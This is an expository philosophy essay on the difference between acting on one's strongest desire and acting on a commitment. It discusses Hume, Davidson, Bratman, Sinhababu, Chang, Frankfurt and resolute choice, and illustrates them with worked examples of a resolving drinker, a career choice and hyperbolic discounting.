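# Inclinational and Committal Agency: Acting on Desires and Binding Oneself to Commitments

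## What the distinction says

In the philosophy of action, inclinational agency is acting on one's strongest desire, given what one believes. Committal agency is acting on a decision or commitment that persists even when one's current desires favor something else. Most people do both in a day. For example, someone might order soup because she feels like soup, then go to the dentist because she decided to last week. Philosophers disagree about whether acting on the earlier decision requires any mental state besides desires and beliefs, and about whether it makes sense to carry out a decision when one no longer feels like it.

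A woman decides to stop drinking. Three weeks later, a party host offers her a glass of wine, and she wants it.

If she acts only on her desires, she will probably drink it, even though she still wants to quit. The philosopher Richard Holton describes the same problem for a smoker in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, and his reasoning applies to her too. She prefers giving up for good soon to not giving up. When the glass is in front of her, she also prefers drinking it to refusing it, since one glass does little harm and the pleasure is immediate. These preferences do not conflict, because she can drink this glass and still give up soon afterwards. So she drinks it. The same reasoning applies at the next party, and she never gives up, even if she wants to give up more than she wants any particular glass. Holton assumes the preference for the glass appears only when the glass is near.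 If she had it all the time, for every glass, she would simply have failed to add up her preferences.

The drinker who has committed to abstaining may want the wine just as much, but she treats the question of whether to drink it as settled. She decided three weeks ago, foreseeing evenings like this one, so she declines the host's offer, perhaps with some effort, without weighing the wine against her health again. If the host explains that the wine contains no alcohol, she may reconsider, because that information bears on her decision.

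### The belief-desire model

In this literature, a desire is any state of wanting, including reluctant wanting. Someone who visits a tedious uncle out of duty wants to visit him in this sense, even though she does not look forward to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire distinguishes occurrent desires, which are playing some part in a person's mental life at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. The drinker's wish to be healthy is a standing desire for most of the day. She still has it while she is thinking about train times, and it becomes occurrent when she passes the clinic. A person need not act on an occurrent desire. The drinker's desire for the wine is occurrent even while she refuses the wine. An inclination is the pull of such a desire toward some act.

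An inclinational agent therefore need not be impulsive. A prudent person whose lasting wish for health regularly outweighs her taste for wine still acts on her strongest desire.

The model behind this picture goes back to David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason and passion do not fight each other, though people commonly talk as if they do. Reason discovers facts and connections, but only passions move anyone to act. On this view, a drinker who refuses a drink does so because a calm desire has overcome a violent one. People mistake calm desires for reason because they cause little stir in the mind.

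Donald Davidson turned the idea into a theory of intentional action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, his 1963 paper traced an intentional action to a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude toward actions with some feature and the belief that this action has it. The drinker reaches for the glass because she wants something to relax her and believes that wine will. At the time, Davidson thought that speaking of her intention only redescribed the reaching in terms of this attitude and belief, and did not refer to a further state of mind.

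This led to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, which holds that something is an intentional action when the right mental states cause it in the right way. The words "in the right way" are needed because the same mental states can also cause something unintentional. If the drinker wants to be rid of the glass, and the wish makes her so nervous that she drops it, her desire has caused what she wanted, but she did not get rid of the glass on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain and still argue about how to rule it out.

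The model also needs a measure of strength. On the usual definition, one desire is stronger than another if the person is disposed to act on it when all else is equal and she believes that she can satisfy either but not both. That comes close to making the model true by definition. Whether the drinker refuses or drinks, she must have wanted to do that more, so nothing she does could count against the model. The claim that committal agency exceeds the model is therefore informative only if one can gauge the strength of a desire without looking at what the person did. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* suggests some other measures. It argues that desires are stronger or weaker along several dimensions, none of them privileged, including how often an occurrent want recurs and how long a standing desire lasts. The drinker's wish for health could then be the stronger desire in one respect, because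 she has had it for years, and the weaker in another, because she hardly feels it at ten in the evening.

Davidson came to think that he had left something out. On the bus to the party, the drinker already intends to refuse but has not yet acted, so there is no action for the word "intention" to redescribe. In 1978 he accepted such "pure intending" as a real state, and most philosophers of action have since followed him, though a minority still tries to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs. The standard theory can accommodate such intentions by adding them to its list of causes. Alfred Mele defends the theory by pointing out that it is about what it is to act intentionally at all and was never an account of self-control or other refined forms of agency. On that reading, the objection is only that the belief-desire model does not yet cover committal agency, not that the model is false.

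### Intention, resolution and commitment

An intention is the state of having decided to do something, not merely wanting to do it. *A Hybrid View of Commitment* (Alonso 2024) describes the difference in terms of settling. A person can want to see a film tonight, know that it is on at the local cinema, and stay home with a novel while still wanting to see it, without anything being wrong with her desire. If she intended to see it, she would normally at least try to go, unless she changed her mind or met an obstacle. Intending to go would also lead her to work out the means, such as when to leave, whereas merely wanting to go would give her no particular reason to do so. And she would not normally reconsider her decision unless something relevant changed. The tendency of intentions to resist reconsideration is central to Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention.

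Deciding also differs from judging which option is best. People often decide while indifferent between the options, or because they have run out of time to compare them, according to a review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The drinker, for example, had to choose a day to stop, even though a Monday was no better than a Tuesday.

Her decision was special, though, because she expected to want wine at parties and made the decision partly to withstand that desire. Holton calls this sort of intention a resolution. Someone who changes her plans about where to eat because of a new desire is at most fickle, but the drinker is open to the more serious charge of weak will if she gives in to the desire that her resolution was meant to defeat. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, likewise uses resolutions to distinguish intentions that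 one may revise on a whim from those that one may not.

Holton adds a condition of reasonableness, defining weakness of will as the *unreasonable* revision of a resolution in the face of the desires it was meant to defeat. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty by the second day, shows no weakness by drinking, because holding out would be stubborn. Weakness of will also differs from akrasia, the older notion of acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A meat-eater who thinks all the arguments favour giving up meat, but has never intended to do so, is akratic without being weak-willed.

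An agent makes a commitment, in the sense used here, when she settles for herself what she will do or value and treats the question as closed. Alonso thinks that this takes more than intending. A mere intention lasts as long as nothing relevant changes, while a committed person holds on even when she acquires *some* new reasons to do otherwise. He thinks she is firmer because she endorses reasons for the act, and so he allows commitment to come in degrees. In one of his examples, Claire plans to go to law school because she cares about defending vulnerable people, and she turns down a holiday to study for the entrance test. Harold, who merely liked the idea of following a family tradition, takes the holiday and drops the plan. Tom discovers that he had been trying, without realising it, to please his parents. On Alonso's view, Tom intended to go to law school but was never committed to it,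 because he had not endorsed any reason for going.

The labels "inclinational" and "committal" are not standard, and the contrast appears under other names. Bratman writes of planning agency. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, treat resolve as a separate rational capacity for maintaining one's intentions. Wallace (2001) calls his view "volitionalist" because it credits rational agents with a power of self-determination beyond their susceptibility to desires and beliefs. Some writers contrast commitment with preference. These terms differ somewhat in meaning. Planning is largely about coordinating with other people and with one's later self, and one can plan a week in detail without expecting to be tempted by anything.

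### Desires that last, and car keys

Another guest who sees the drinker refuse the glass could easily be wrong to conclude that the drinker has committed herself.

The drinker might just have a strong and lasting desire to be sober, perhaps because her father drank himself to death and the smell of wine reminds her of it. Then she refuses wine for the same sort of reason that someone who dislikes olives refuses them, and if the desire faded, she would start drinking again without feeling that she had gone back on anything. A desire about her own desires would not change this. Harry Frankfurt made such second-order desires central to personhood, and the drinker may well wish that she did not want wine. But that wish can also be strong one evening and weak the next, and she can have it without having decided anything.

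Or she might have made sure that her desires no longer make a difference. Suppose she finds it hardest not to drink on evenings at home, the nearest shop selling wine is a drive away, and she gives her car keys to a neighbour at six o'clock. This is precommitment, which means changing one's future options or incentives in advance so that later desires lead to the chosen act. At nine she would drive to the shop if she could, but she stays sober. The belief-desire model easily explains this. She wants wine but believes she can't get any, so she watches television. If people drink less in a field trial of a device like this, it doesn't follow that any of them kept a commitment.

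*Making Up One's Self* argues that arranging things in advance is compatible with genuine commitment, provided that one thinks of the commitment as directed at an extended activity that begins with the arrangements. On that view, the drinker can begin carrying out her decision by handing over the keys. But she might also hand them over only to guard against a later self whom she expects to have no commitment at all.

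### Persistence and binding

Persistence means that a goal survives changes in circumstance or motivation, for whatever reason. Binding means that the agent treats an earlier undertaking as something it must answer to. All the drinkers so far who stayed sober showed persistence, but only the committed one's sobriety has to involve binding.

Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, observes that pursuing any goal seems to take some persistence, since an agent that gave up at the slightest obstacle would hardly count as pursuing anything. A dog chasing someone down the street will go around a parked car to keep up the chase. It may even have reasons for the chase, but it does not grasp them as reasons, and nobody can ask it to justify itself. A human pursuer has to answer for what he is doing. Ferrero is discussing conduct in general, and binding is narrower. The drinker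 could owe the other guests an explanation for many things, but she is bound because she counts her own decision among the things she has to answer to.

How an agent reacts to failure can show whether she was bound. Holton remarks that regret over an option one did not choose feels different from the shame or guilt of abandoning a resolution. If a drinker accepts the glass and thinks the next morning "I went back on it", she was bound the night before, even though she did not stay sober. If she has no such thought, she probably was not bound. *Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* makes a similar distinction for norms in general. A system that complies with a norm without being committed to it shows "mere conformance" and deserves no praise. If it violates the norm, it is incompetent, whereas a committed agent that does the same is, at first sight, to blame. Since both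 look the same when they comply, an agent's successes are poor evidence of whether it is committed.

The agent's statements to other people are not a reliable guide either. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, notes that "I've committed myself" can mean that the speaker has made the commitment to herself, or that others may now rely on her to follow through, and that she can bring about the second insincerely. The drinker, for example, may have announced her decision to her sister just to end an argument.

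*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), which asks whether artificial agents maintain commitments or only execute instructions, calls for more demanding tests. These would examine whether an agent keeps its commitments when it loses something by doing so and has no current instruction to keep them, and whether it revises them in response to reasons. A strong enough desire would also make an agent persist with a goal despite such losses. Revising for reasons comes closer to binding, but an agent that dropped a goal because the facts had changed might only be tracking the facts. Stronger evidence would be that the agent treats the earlier undertaking itself as a consideration, for instance by explaining why the new facts release it. Evidence about commitment, whether it comes from a laboratory, a nursery or a language model, therefore has to show both whether the goal persisted and whether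 the agent treated itself as bound.

Whether anyone can actually bind herself is a separate question. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* reports a long-standing doubt about promises to oneself. The person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. If the drinker can release herself whenever she likes, it is hard to see what binds her. The definition of binding avoids this difficulty because it depends only on how she treats her decision, but if the doubt is correct, she is mistaken to treat it as binding.

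It also matters how she could justify sticking to her decision with the glass in front of her. Christine Korsgaard, whom Alonso quotes, thinks that a person who sticks to an end against temptation needs a better justification than that it is "what I wanted yesterday". Wallace replies that she has one, because it is what she *resolved* to do. Wallace's example is a man who, in a spiteful mood, has resolved to burn his roommate's books and sees nothing good in it. Alonso is not persuaded, since people can form intentions for no reason, and then "I resolved to" justifies no more than "I wanted to". The book-burner seems to me to favour Alonso, but he is an odd test case because he never had a reason to burn the books. The drinker had good reasons for her decision, and it remains open whether making it adds anything to them.

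## Whether commitment is more than a kind of desire

Nora has offers from a law school and a doctoral programme in philosophy. In May she accepts the philosophy offer. In July a law firm offers to pay her fees if she chooses law after all, and for several weeks she wakes up wanting to be a lawyer. In September she starts the doctorate. Philosophers could agree on these facts but disagree about what made her stick with philosophy. Humeans, who follow Hume in explaining action by desires and beliefs alone, think that some desire did. Their opponents think that in May she entered a state that is more than any desire, however strong or lasting.

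### Commitment as a desire

On one view, intending something is just wanting it most, and Robert Audi proposed an account close to this in 1973. Mintoff (2002) points out in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* that, on this account, someone who forms an intention to mow a lawn comes to want to mow it more than she wants to do anything else. The account is attractive because it easily explains why mowing would then be rational for her. But it fits Nora's July badly. It implies that she stopped intending to do the doctorate on the mornings when she wanted law more, even though she never reopened the question and spent the afternoons looking for a flat near the university. Audi could answer that her standing desire for philosophy remained stronger throughout, but he would then need a measure of a desire's strength other than how it feels or what the person ends up doing.

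Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, gives a more careful account, on which an intention is a desire in the right surroundings. He sets out three conditions that are jointly sufficient for having one. In Nora's case they come to this:

1. She wants to become a philosopher.
2. She believes that September will come, and that enrolling then would make her more likely to become one.
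3. If she believed that September had come, this desire and this belief would start her enrolling without any further practical reasoning.

The force behind an act is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the act raises the expected probability of satisfying it. Suppose Nora's desire for philosophy has strength 10 and enrolling raises her chance of an academic career by 0.3. The force is 3. If her desire for law has strength 4 and law school raises her chance of a legal career by 0.6, the force is 2.4, so she enrols for the doctorate. In July the desire for law might climb to 6, which gives a force of 3.6. Her desire for philosophy still counts as an intention if the desire for law subsides by September, because the third condition concerns what she would do then. If the stronger desire for law lasted, she would go to law school, and her desire for philosophy would no longer count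 as an intention.

So on this account an intention cannot survive being outweighed by a stronger desire. A committal agent, however, is supposed to be able to hold to a decision while wanting something else more. Whenever Nora seems to do that, Sinhababu has to find a further desire that helped outweigh the competing one, such as a wish to be someone who finishes what she starts. One can nearly always suggest such a desire, which makes the account hard to refute or confirm. He presents it as a theory of how human minds produce intentions, not as a definition, and he allows that angels, aliens or artificial intelligences might have intentions that are constituted differently. King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, a commentary on Sinhababu's later book, asks for a clearer account of how intention differs from practical reasoning.

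Another reduction explains commitment in terms of desires about desires. Nora wants to be a lawyer and wants to be a philosopher, and she also wants the desire for philosophy to be the one that moves her. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt used this structure to explain what makes a desire truly a person's own. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is only another desire. If Nora can be conflicted about her career, she can also be conflicted about which desire should move her, and a third-order desire would not help. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress, writing that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. This may well be true, but it relies on commitment to explain a desire's authority, so it cannot also reduce commitment to desire.

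### Plans and the reasons behind them

Michael Bratman's planning theory is the most influential case for treating intention as a state of its own. He starts from how intentions work differently from desires. Once Nora has decided on philosophy, she tends not to reconsider, which Bratman calls inertia. She also tends to look for what she needs to carry out her decision, such as a flat.

He then points to norms that apply to intentions but not to desires. Nora can want both careers while knowing that she cannot have both, but she would be making a mistake if she *intended* both. She would also be making a mistake if she intended to enrol, knew that she had to register by August, and had no intention of registering. As Alonso reports, Bratman thinks that planners also accept these norms as governing their own intentions. He takes intentions governed by such norms to serve coordination, since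 Nora and her future flatmate can both plan on her being in the city in September.

Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, separates the theory's descriptive claim, that intention is a distinct state of mind, from its normative claim, that intentions bear directly on whether an action is rational. The Humean reply is much better against the descriptive claim. Desires already direct attention and prompt people to reason about how to get what they want. In Sinhababu's example, someone knows enough to work out how to enter her house without a key, but works it out only when she has locked herself out. Nora's search for a flat could come about in the same way. A Humean can explain inertia by saying that the desires behind a decision usually last, and that people dislike going over a tiring question twice.

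The norms are harder for a Humean to explain. Sinhababu says he is not offering an account of what makes action rational. Someone else might add that intending two incompatible careers is foolish because it wastes effort, and so is a poor way of getting what one wants. Inconsistent plans do usually waste effort, but Nora seems to have made a mistake even if she drops one of the plans before wasting any, and her mistake is not that she wants the wrong things. This is the best evidence for Bratman's view.

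The norm of consistency is not enough to bind Nora to her existing plan. If she notices that she has come to intend careers in both law and philosophy, the norm requires her to give one up, but she could satisfy it by giving up either. Only the norm of stability favours the plan she already had, and whether she has any reason to follow that norm is a question about the rationality of keeping commitments.

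Alonso thinks intentions alone are even less stable than Bratman's readers suppose. If you are doodling in a coffee shop for no reason and a pleasant neighbour comes in, you stop to talk to him. Almost any sufficient reason would have made you stop. If the neighbour is obnoxious instead, you carry on doodling so that he won't notice you, and when your spouse suggests leaving to run an errand, you ask to stay a little longer. You intended to doodle in both cases, but in the second you have endorsed a reason to do so, and your intention survives a request that would have ended it in the first. Alonso therefore holds a hybrid view, on which commitment requires endorsed reasons as well as an intention. Endorsement alone is not sufficient either, because people can accept that they have decisive reason to do something and never form the intention.

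A Humean will suspect that the endorsed reasons are just more desires, and one of Alonso's examples encourages the suspicion. Someone decides in the morning to run five miles that evening, but after a stressful day she would rather go to the bar. If she had decided to run for her health, she goes to the bar. If somebody had offered her a large sum of money to run, she runs. Alonso counts her as more committed in the second case, but "she wanted the money more than the drink" seems to explain it completely. He can reply that judging the money to be worth more differs from wanting it more, since a weak-willed person can judge one thing to be worth more and still want another more. Even so, the money keeps her to the run, and it would have been as good a reason to run that evening if she had decided nothing in the morning. The hybrid view explains why some intentions outlast others, but the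 morning's decision itself plays little part in that explanation.

### Goals that are not one's own

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen attacked economists' tendency to assume that people always choose what they prefer and prefer what makes them better off. Sen distinguished two ways in which concern for others can affect a choice. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and your own welfare is at stake. If the knowledge leaves you no worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. Commitment in this sense can lead people to choose an option they expect to be worse for themselves than another available option.

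Sen illustrated this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. A invites B to choose, and B takes the large one. A complains that this is unfair. B asks which one A would have taken, and A says the small one. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. Sen remarks that B would be right if A had been acting from sympathy, because A would then have been glad for B to have the large apple. A's anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple from commitment, while still wanting the large one.

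This shows little against Hume. Hume never held that people want only their own welfare, and a Humean can say that A wanted to behave decently more than he wanted the large apple. But Sen also held that commitment can displace a person's goals altogether, so that she acts on goals that are not hers. *Commitment as Motivation* poses a dilemma for this stronger claim. Suppose Nora's home town paid for her schooling in the hope of getting a lawyer, and she goes to law school for that reason, although she does not have that goal herself. If the town's goal moves her from outside, her action does not express her agency. If it moves her from within, it has become one of her goals, and nothing has displaced her goals.

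The paper responds to this dilemma with what it calls tacit commitments, which regulate behaviour without becoming conscious or explicit. For instance, it might never occur to Nora to lie and tell the town that she had failed the entrance test. Honesty is not one of her goals, but it limits how she pursues them. Because it works within her without being a goal, it avoids both sides of the dilemma. A Humean can answer that a standing aversion to lying could also guide her without her being aware of it. Also, the less aware Nora is of such a rule, the less she can be said to have settled on it, and the more it looks like a habit she picked up from her parents.

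### Inclinations and principles

Kantians find something like commitment in ordinary cases of acting on a desire. They start from the idea of a maxim, a principle that a person acts on, such as "I will take whichever career pays better". Viljanen (2020), in *Kant on Moral Agency*, traces the wide influence of what Henry Allison called the Incorporation Thesis. According to this thesis, an inclination affects a rational agent but can move her to act only if she takes it to be a sufficient reason, which means adopting a maxim of satisfying it. Adopting the maxim is her own free act, not an effect of the inclination. So Nora's longing in July cannot make her go to law school unless she first makes it her principle to follow it.

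If that is correct, no adult acts on inclination alone, and inclinational agency as the belief-desire model describes it does not exist. Viljanen doubts that Kant thought so. He points out that people routinely adopt a principle of healthy eating and then eat the cake on impulse, and Kant refers in his lectures to actions that come from inclinations *or* from maxims. The passage that defenders of the thesis usually cite concerns only the power of choice, which is one part of what Kant called the faculty of desire. On Viljanen's reading, a moral maxim, a prudential maxim or a bare inclination can each determine what a person does.

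Kantians also disagree about whether this picture should divide the mind in two. Tamar Schapiro thinks it should. Inclinations arise without our choosing them, they do not go away when we change our minds, and we are not to blame for having them in the way we are for acting on them. She concludes that they come from a non-rational part of us, an "inner animal", and compares having an inclination to walking a dog that tugs at its lead. On her view, when someone queuing for a roller coaster feels an impulse to run away even though she has judged the ride to be safe, the impulse comes from the inner animal, and argument cannot remove it.

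Merritt, in *Kant and Psychological Monism*, replies that Kant defined inclination as *habitual* desire. An adult forms such a habit by repeatedly satisfying a desire, each time treating it, usually without noticing, as a good enough reason. Her inclinations therefore develop from past commitments. Merritt borrows Kant's image for the passions, a river that digs itself ever deeper into its bed. The current carries a person along without her consent, but her own habits of thought have shaped the channel. Merritt adds that if inclinations came from an inner animal, they would reveal nothing about who we are, and it would be hard to explain why unwelcome ones make us uncomfortable. Schapiro's view makes Nora's wish to be a lawyer the pull of an inner animal, whereas on Merritt's view it probably comes from years of treating security as a reason for doing things, and Nora is partly responsible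 for it.

The Humean denies that an inclination needs a maxim before it can move anyone. Sinhababu accepts that people sometimes choose which of their reasons to act on. Someone might write a book purely for the satisfaction of writing it, even though her desire for lasting fame is stronger. He explains this by a strong second-order desire that keeps the desire for fame from motivating her. Controlling one's motives in this way takes self-knowledge and often fails. Most actions involve no such control, and Sinhababu counts it in favour of his account that it does not require any.

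The Kantian view also has trouble explaining akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. Korsgaard identifies willing an end with giving oneself a law, and Wallace's *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* objects that such a view cannot make sense of akrasia. Nora might think that law is clearly the wiser choice and still decide on philosophy. She could not do so if deciding on philosophy were the same as endorsing it as justified, but people evidently can make such decisions.

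### What a person cannot bring herself to do

In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), Frankfurt discussed people who find that they cannot act otherwise. His example is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other." Luther was physically able to recant and could no doubt think of reasons to do so, but he could not bring himself to will it. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. An addict may also be unable to do otherwise, but he may be fighting a force he wants to be rid of. Luther did not want to overcome his inability, because it came from what he cared about.

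Suppose Nora gives in to the law firm in August, goes to the law school to register, and finds that she cannot sign the form. She has learned that philosophy matters to her in a way she never decided on. A Humean can accept all of this, since for Frankfurt caring about something is largely wanting it and wanting to keep wanting it.

It is doubtful that love, as Frankfurt describes it, is a commitment in the sense of settling a question for oneself. In a later example, he describes a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and decides to do it. She then finds that she cannot go through with it, though she has not changed her mind about what is best. Her love, which she stands behind, keeps her from carrying out the one thing she had settled. Such love seems to limit the commitments a person can carry out, and need not be a commitment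 itself.

### Committing and drifting

On the views so far, a commitment at most holds a person to reasons or desires that she already had. Ruth Chang argues that it can create a reason. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, begins with choices like Nora's, where each option is better in some ways and neither seems at least as good overall. One might think that two such careers must be equally good. Her "small improvement argument" is meant to show that they are not:

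1. For Nora, neither career is better than the other.
2. A legal career with a somewhat higher salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than philosophy.
4. If the two original careers had been equally good, the higher salary would have made law better than philosophy. So they were not equally good.

Many philosophers infer that the careers cannot be compared. Chang disagrees, because people do deliberate rationally about such choices and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one option. She proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being *on a par*. Two options are on a par when there is a real difference in value between them but the difference does not favour either. It can happen when they are very different in kind and yet in the same neighbourhood of value overall, like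 an original but muddled essay and a tidy but derivative one that both deserve a B. She matches each relation to a response:

| How the options compare | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| One is better | Choose it |
| They are equally good | Pick either, for example by tossing a coin |
| They are incomparable | Plump for one, which is not an exercise of reason at all |
| They are on a par | Commit to one, or drift into one |

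Nora commits by putting her will behind a feature of an option, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy. That excitement was already a reason to choose philosophy, and her commitment makes it a second one. Chang calls this second reason will-based, and calls reasons that do not depend on the will in this way *given* reasons. Nora may then have most reason to do philosophy. Someone else with the same two offers could commit to financial security and have most reason to do law. Nora could also drift into law, as Chang suggests many law students do, because it is the easiest path or would please her parents. She would be choosing law intentionally, and not irrationally, but without giving herself a new reason.

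Chang denies that committing in this sense is a kind of promising. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* she asks whether you have a reason to give Harry the $50 he needs for a Broadway ticket. You may if he is your lover, but you generally don't if he is just anyone. A promise to Harry would give you a reason because of a principle that already applied to you, that one should do what one has promised. Chang thinks the special reasons of a committed relationship are grounded in the commitment itself, not in such a principle. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?* she considers explanations of how willing creates reasons that appeal to the norms of a practice, normative principles, human interests or values, and finds them all inadequate. She concludes that the explanation must lie elsewhere, but a sceptic could equally conclude that we have no power to create reasons by willing.

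Humeans can reply that a new desire would have the same effect as a commitment. If Nora came to want intellectual excitement much more than before, she would have more reason to do philosophy, at least if desires provide reasons. Chang answers that committing is an exercise of Nora's will, whereas a desire either comes over her or doesn't. On Chang's view, only an exercise of will would make it up to Nora which career she has most reason to pursue. This answer has some force, but Chang's own argument raises a difficulty for it. A higher salary did not settle the choice between options that are on a par, so why should one more reason in favour of philosophy settle it? Chang holds that will-based reasons "step in" when given reasons are on a par, but *Hard Choices* leaves the details of how they do so to her other work.

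Chang's theory distinguishes committing from wanting most sharply, but it does not explain what happened in July. On her view, commitments do not bind a person in the future. You can commit to building a life with George and undo the commitment a moment later if you find that you can no longer put yourself behind his interests. The reason the commitment gives you lasts only as long as you will it. Nora could commit to philosophy wholeheartedly in May and be free of the commitment by July, while someone who drifted into law stays for forty years. We therefore cannot judge whether a person ever committed to a career, in Chang's sense, by how long she has kept to it.

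### Against an ideal of full commitment

Whatever commitment turns out to be, Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, rejects the view that people who follow their desires fall short of real agency and only committed agents have it. He takes agency to involve "determination", the ability to stay on course despite gusts of wind, bad luck and apparently good reasons for giving up, and he thinks different mental designs provide it in different places.

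An agent driven by desires does well while there is something to desire, but a social climber who cares only about his standing among the nobility has nothing left to pursue once a revolution abolishes the nobility. An agent built around plans does well when other people also plan and there is money in reserve. Planning achieves little in a failed state, or in poverty so severe that every small expense disrupts the plan. A third kind of agent does more of whatever is going well and less of whatever is going badly. It can find new goals when the old ones become irrelevant, but a drug that acts directly on its feelings can trap it. Millgram thinks that agents driven purely by goals or plans are immune to this trap.

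Millgram doubts that we understand the idea of an ideal agent that could switch designs whenever its surroundings changed. An agent sticks to a task because it has a stake in it, and that stake depends on the agent's design. A goal-driven agent cares about a task because the task serves its goals. If it turned into an agent without goals of that kind, it is unclear what would keep it at the task, or whether the task would still be the same one. Millgram recommends studying the various limited kinds of agent one at a time, without ranking them by their distance from an ideal.

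Millgram's objection counts against claims that commitment is always better than inclination, but it does not show that the two are the same. If anything, it suggests a way to tell them apart, since agents that break down in different circumstances presumably work differently. A Humean could still say that the planner is a desire-driven agent with unusually well-organised desires. Determination, as Millgram describes it, is persistence. A politician can have it while changing his goals and principles to suit the situation, without thinking he owes anything to his earlier decisions.

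### Knowing whether one is committed

In her first week as a doctoral student, Nora might wonder whether she has committed herself to philosophy or only enrolled. Sarah Paul holds that people normally know their intentions by making decisions. On this view, Nora knows that she intends to finish because she has decided to, and she need not observe her own behaviour. Paul allows that this way of knowing can fail. But even when Anna Karenina decides to break with Vronsky, sees him again, and changes her mind, Paul thinks it is hard to show that she never intended to leave him.

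*Knowing Your Commitments in Action* accepts this for ordinary intentions but not for commitments. If the point of a commitment is to withstand foreseeable temptation, someone who foresees the temptation and does nothing to prepare for it gives us reason to doubt that she made one. Anna could easily have predicted what would happen when she met Vronsky. The paper's other example is Zoe, who decides to become a vegan but keeps putting off making her lunch, and so keeps ending up at the nearest restaurant eating a steak burger. After enough lapses, she wonders whether she ever meant it. According to the paper, she is right to wonder, and she has to consult much the same evidence as her friends would. An occasional lapse proves little, and a speaker who misses her talk because of an unforeseeable panic attack may have been fully committed to giving it. But a regular pattern of failures that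 the person could have foreseen and prevented counts against a commitment.

A Humean can explain why people need outside evidence to know their own commitments. People often misjudge how much they want something and find out from what they do, so if commitments were strong desires, we would expect them to be just as hard to know. The need for outside evidence therefore does not settle whether commitment is more than a kind of desire.

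Zoe's lunches show that her veganism does not persist and that she makes little effort to maintain it, but they may not show that she lacks a commitment. Suppose that after each burger she reproaches herself for going back on her decision, and not merely for eating meat. On the paper's account, her guilt would show that she knows what a commitment requires and that she lacks one. One could also say that she treats herself as bound and is very bad at acting accordingly.

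## Whether it is rational to keep a commitment

A person can decide to do something, learn nothing new, and still prefer to do something else when the time comes. If she does what she decided, she acts against what she now prefers, which looks irrational on the belief-desire model. Philosophers mostly study this problem through invented cases, because they can stipulate exactly what the person wants and knows.

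### How a preference can reverse

Petra can have $50 on day 10 or $100 on day 12, and she has to choose on day 10. She cares less about money the longer she must wait for it. Suppose that she values each reward by this formula:

value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

On day 0 the $50 is ten days away, so its value to her is 50/11, or about 4.5. The $100 is twelve days away and has a value of 100/13, or about 7.7. She therefore prefers to wait for the $100. As the days pass, both values rise, but the value of the $50 rises faster:

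| Day | Value of $50 on day 10 | Value of $100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| 9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

She values the two rewards equally on day 9 and prefers the $50 on day 10, though she has learned nothing new about either reward.

Petra's preference reverses because her formula discounts the early days of a delay more steeply than the later ones. The first day of waiting halves a reward's value, whereas the eleventh takes off only a twelfth of what is left. If she instead took off 10% for every day of delay, the $100 would always be worth 1.62 times as much to her as the $50, and her preference would never change. The psychologist George Ainslie popularized the use of curves like Petra's, called hyperbolic discount curves, to explain temptation. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton uses them to explain the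 smoker who wants each cigarette only when it is near.

### Three policies

If Petra chooses afresh every day, she plans on the $100 for more than a week, then takes the $50 on day 10. She is also easy to exploit. Suppose she starts with a claim to the $50. On day 0 she would pay $3 to exchange it for the $100, because the exchange is worth about 3.1 to her. On day 10 she would pay $15 to change back, because the $35 she would have left is worth more to her now than $100 in two days. She ends up with the $50 she started with and has spent $18.

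If she foresees the reversal, she can restrict her options in advance. On day 0 she would let a bank keep $40 of the $100 in return for refusing to give her the $50 on day 10. By day 8 she would give up no more than about $16, and from day 9 she would give up nothing. This costs money, and it works only if she can find a suitable device in time. If she can't, she can only foresee that she will take the $50. With such a device in place, she doesn't have to keep any commitment on day 10, just as the drinker doesn't have to keep one when her neighbour has her car keys.

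The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third policy, called resolute choice. A resolute Petra decides on day 0 to wait for the $100. On day 10 she waits because that was her plan, even though she would take the $50 if she considered only what lay ahead of her. She gets the full $100 without paying anyone.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two principles that many theorists accept. The linking principle is that it is rational to form an intention only if one expects that it will be rational to carry it out. The standard view, as the notes call it, is that what is rational at a given time depends on how one ranks the options at that time. Together, these imply that Petra cannot rationally intend, on day 0, to wait for the $100. Resolute choice keeps the linking principle but gives up the standard view, letting her ranking from day 0 govern what she does on day 10. The objection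 in the notes is that this makes too little of her agency on day 10, as if she were a machine locked into a plan. That is a little unfair, since a resolute Petra knows she could take the $50. But she does need some reason to defer to her day 0 ranking beyond the fact that she had it first.

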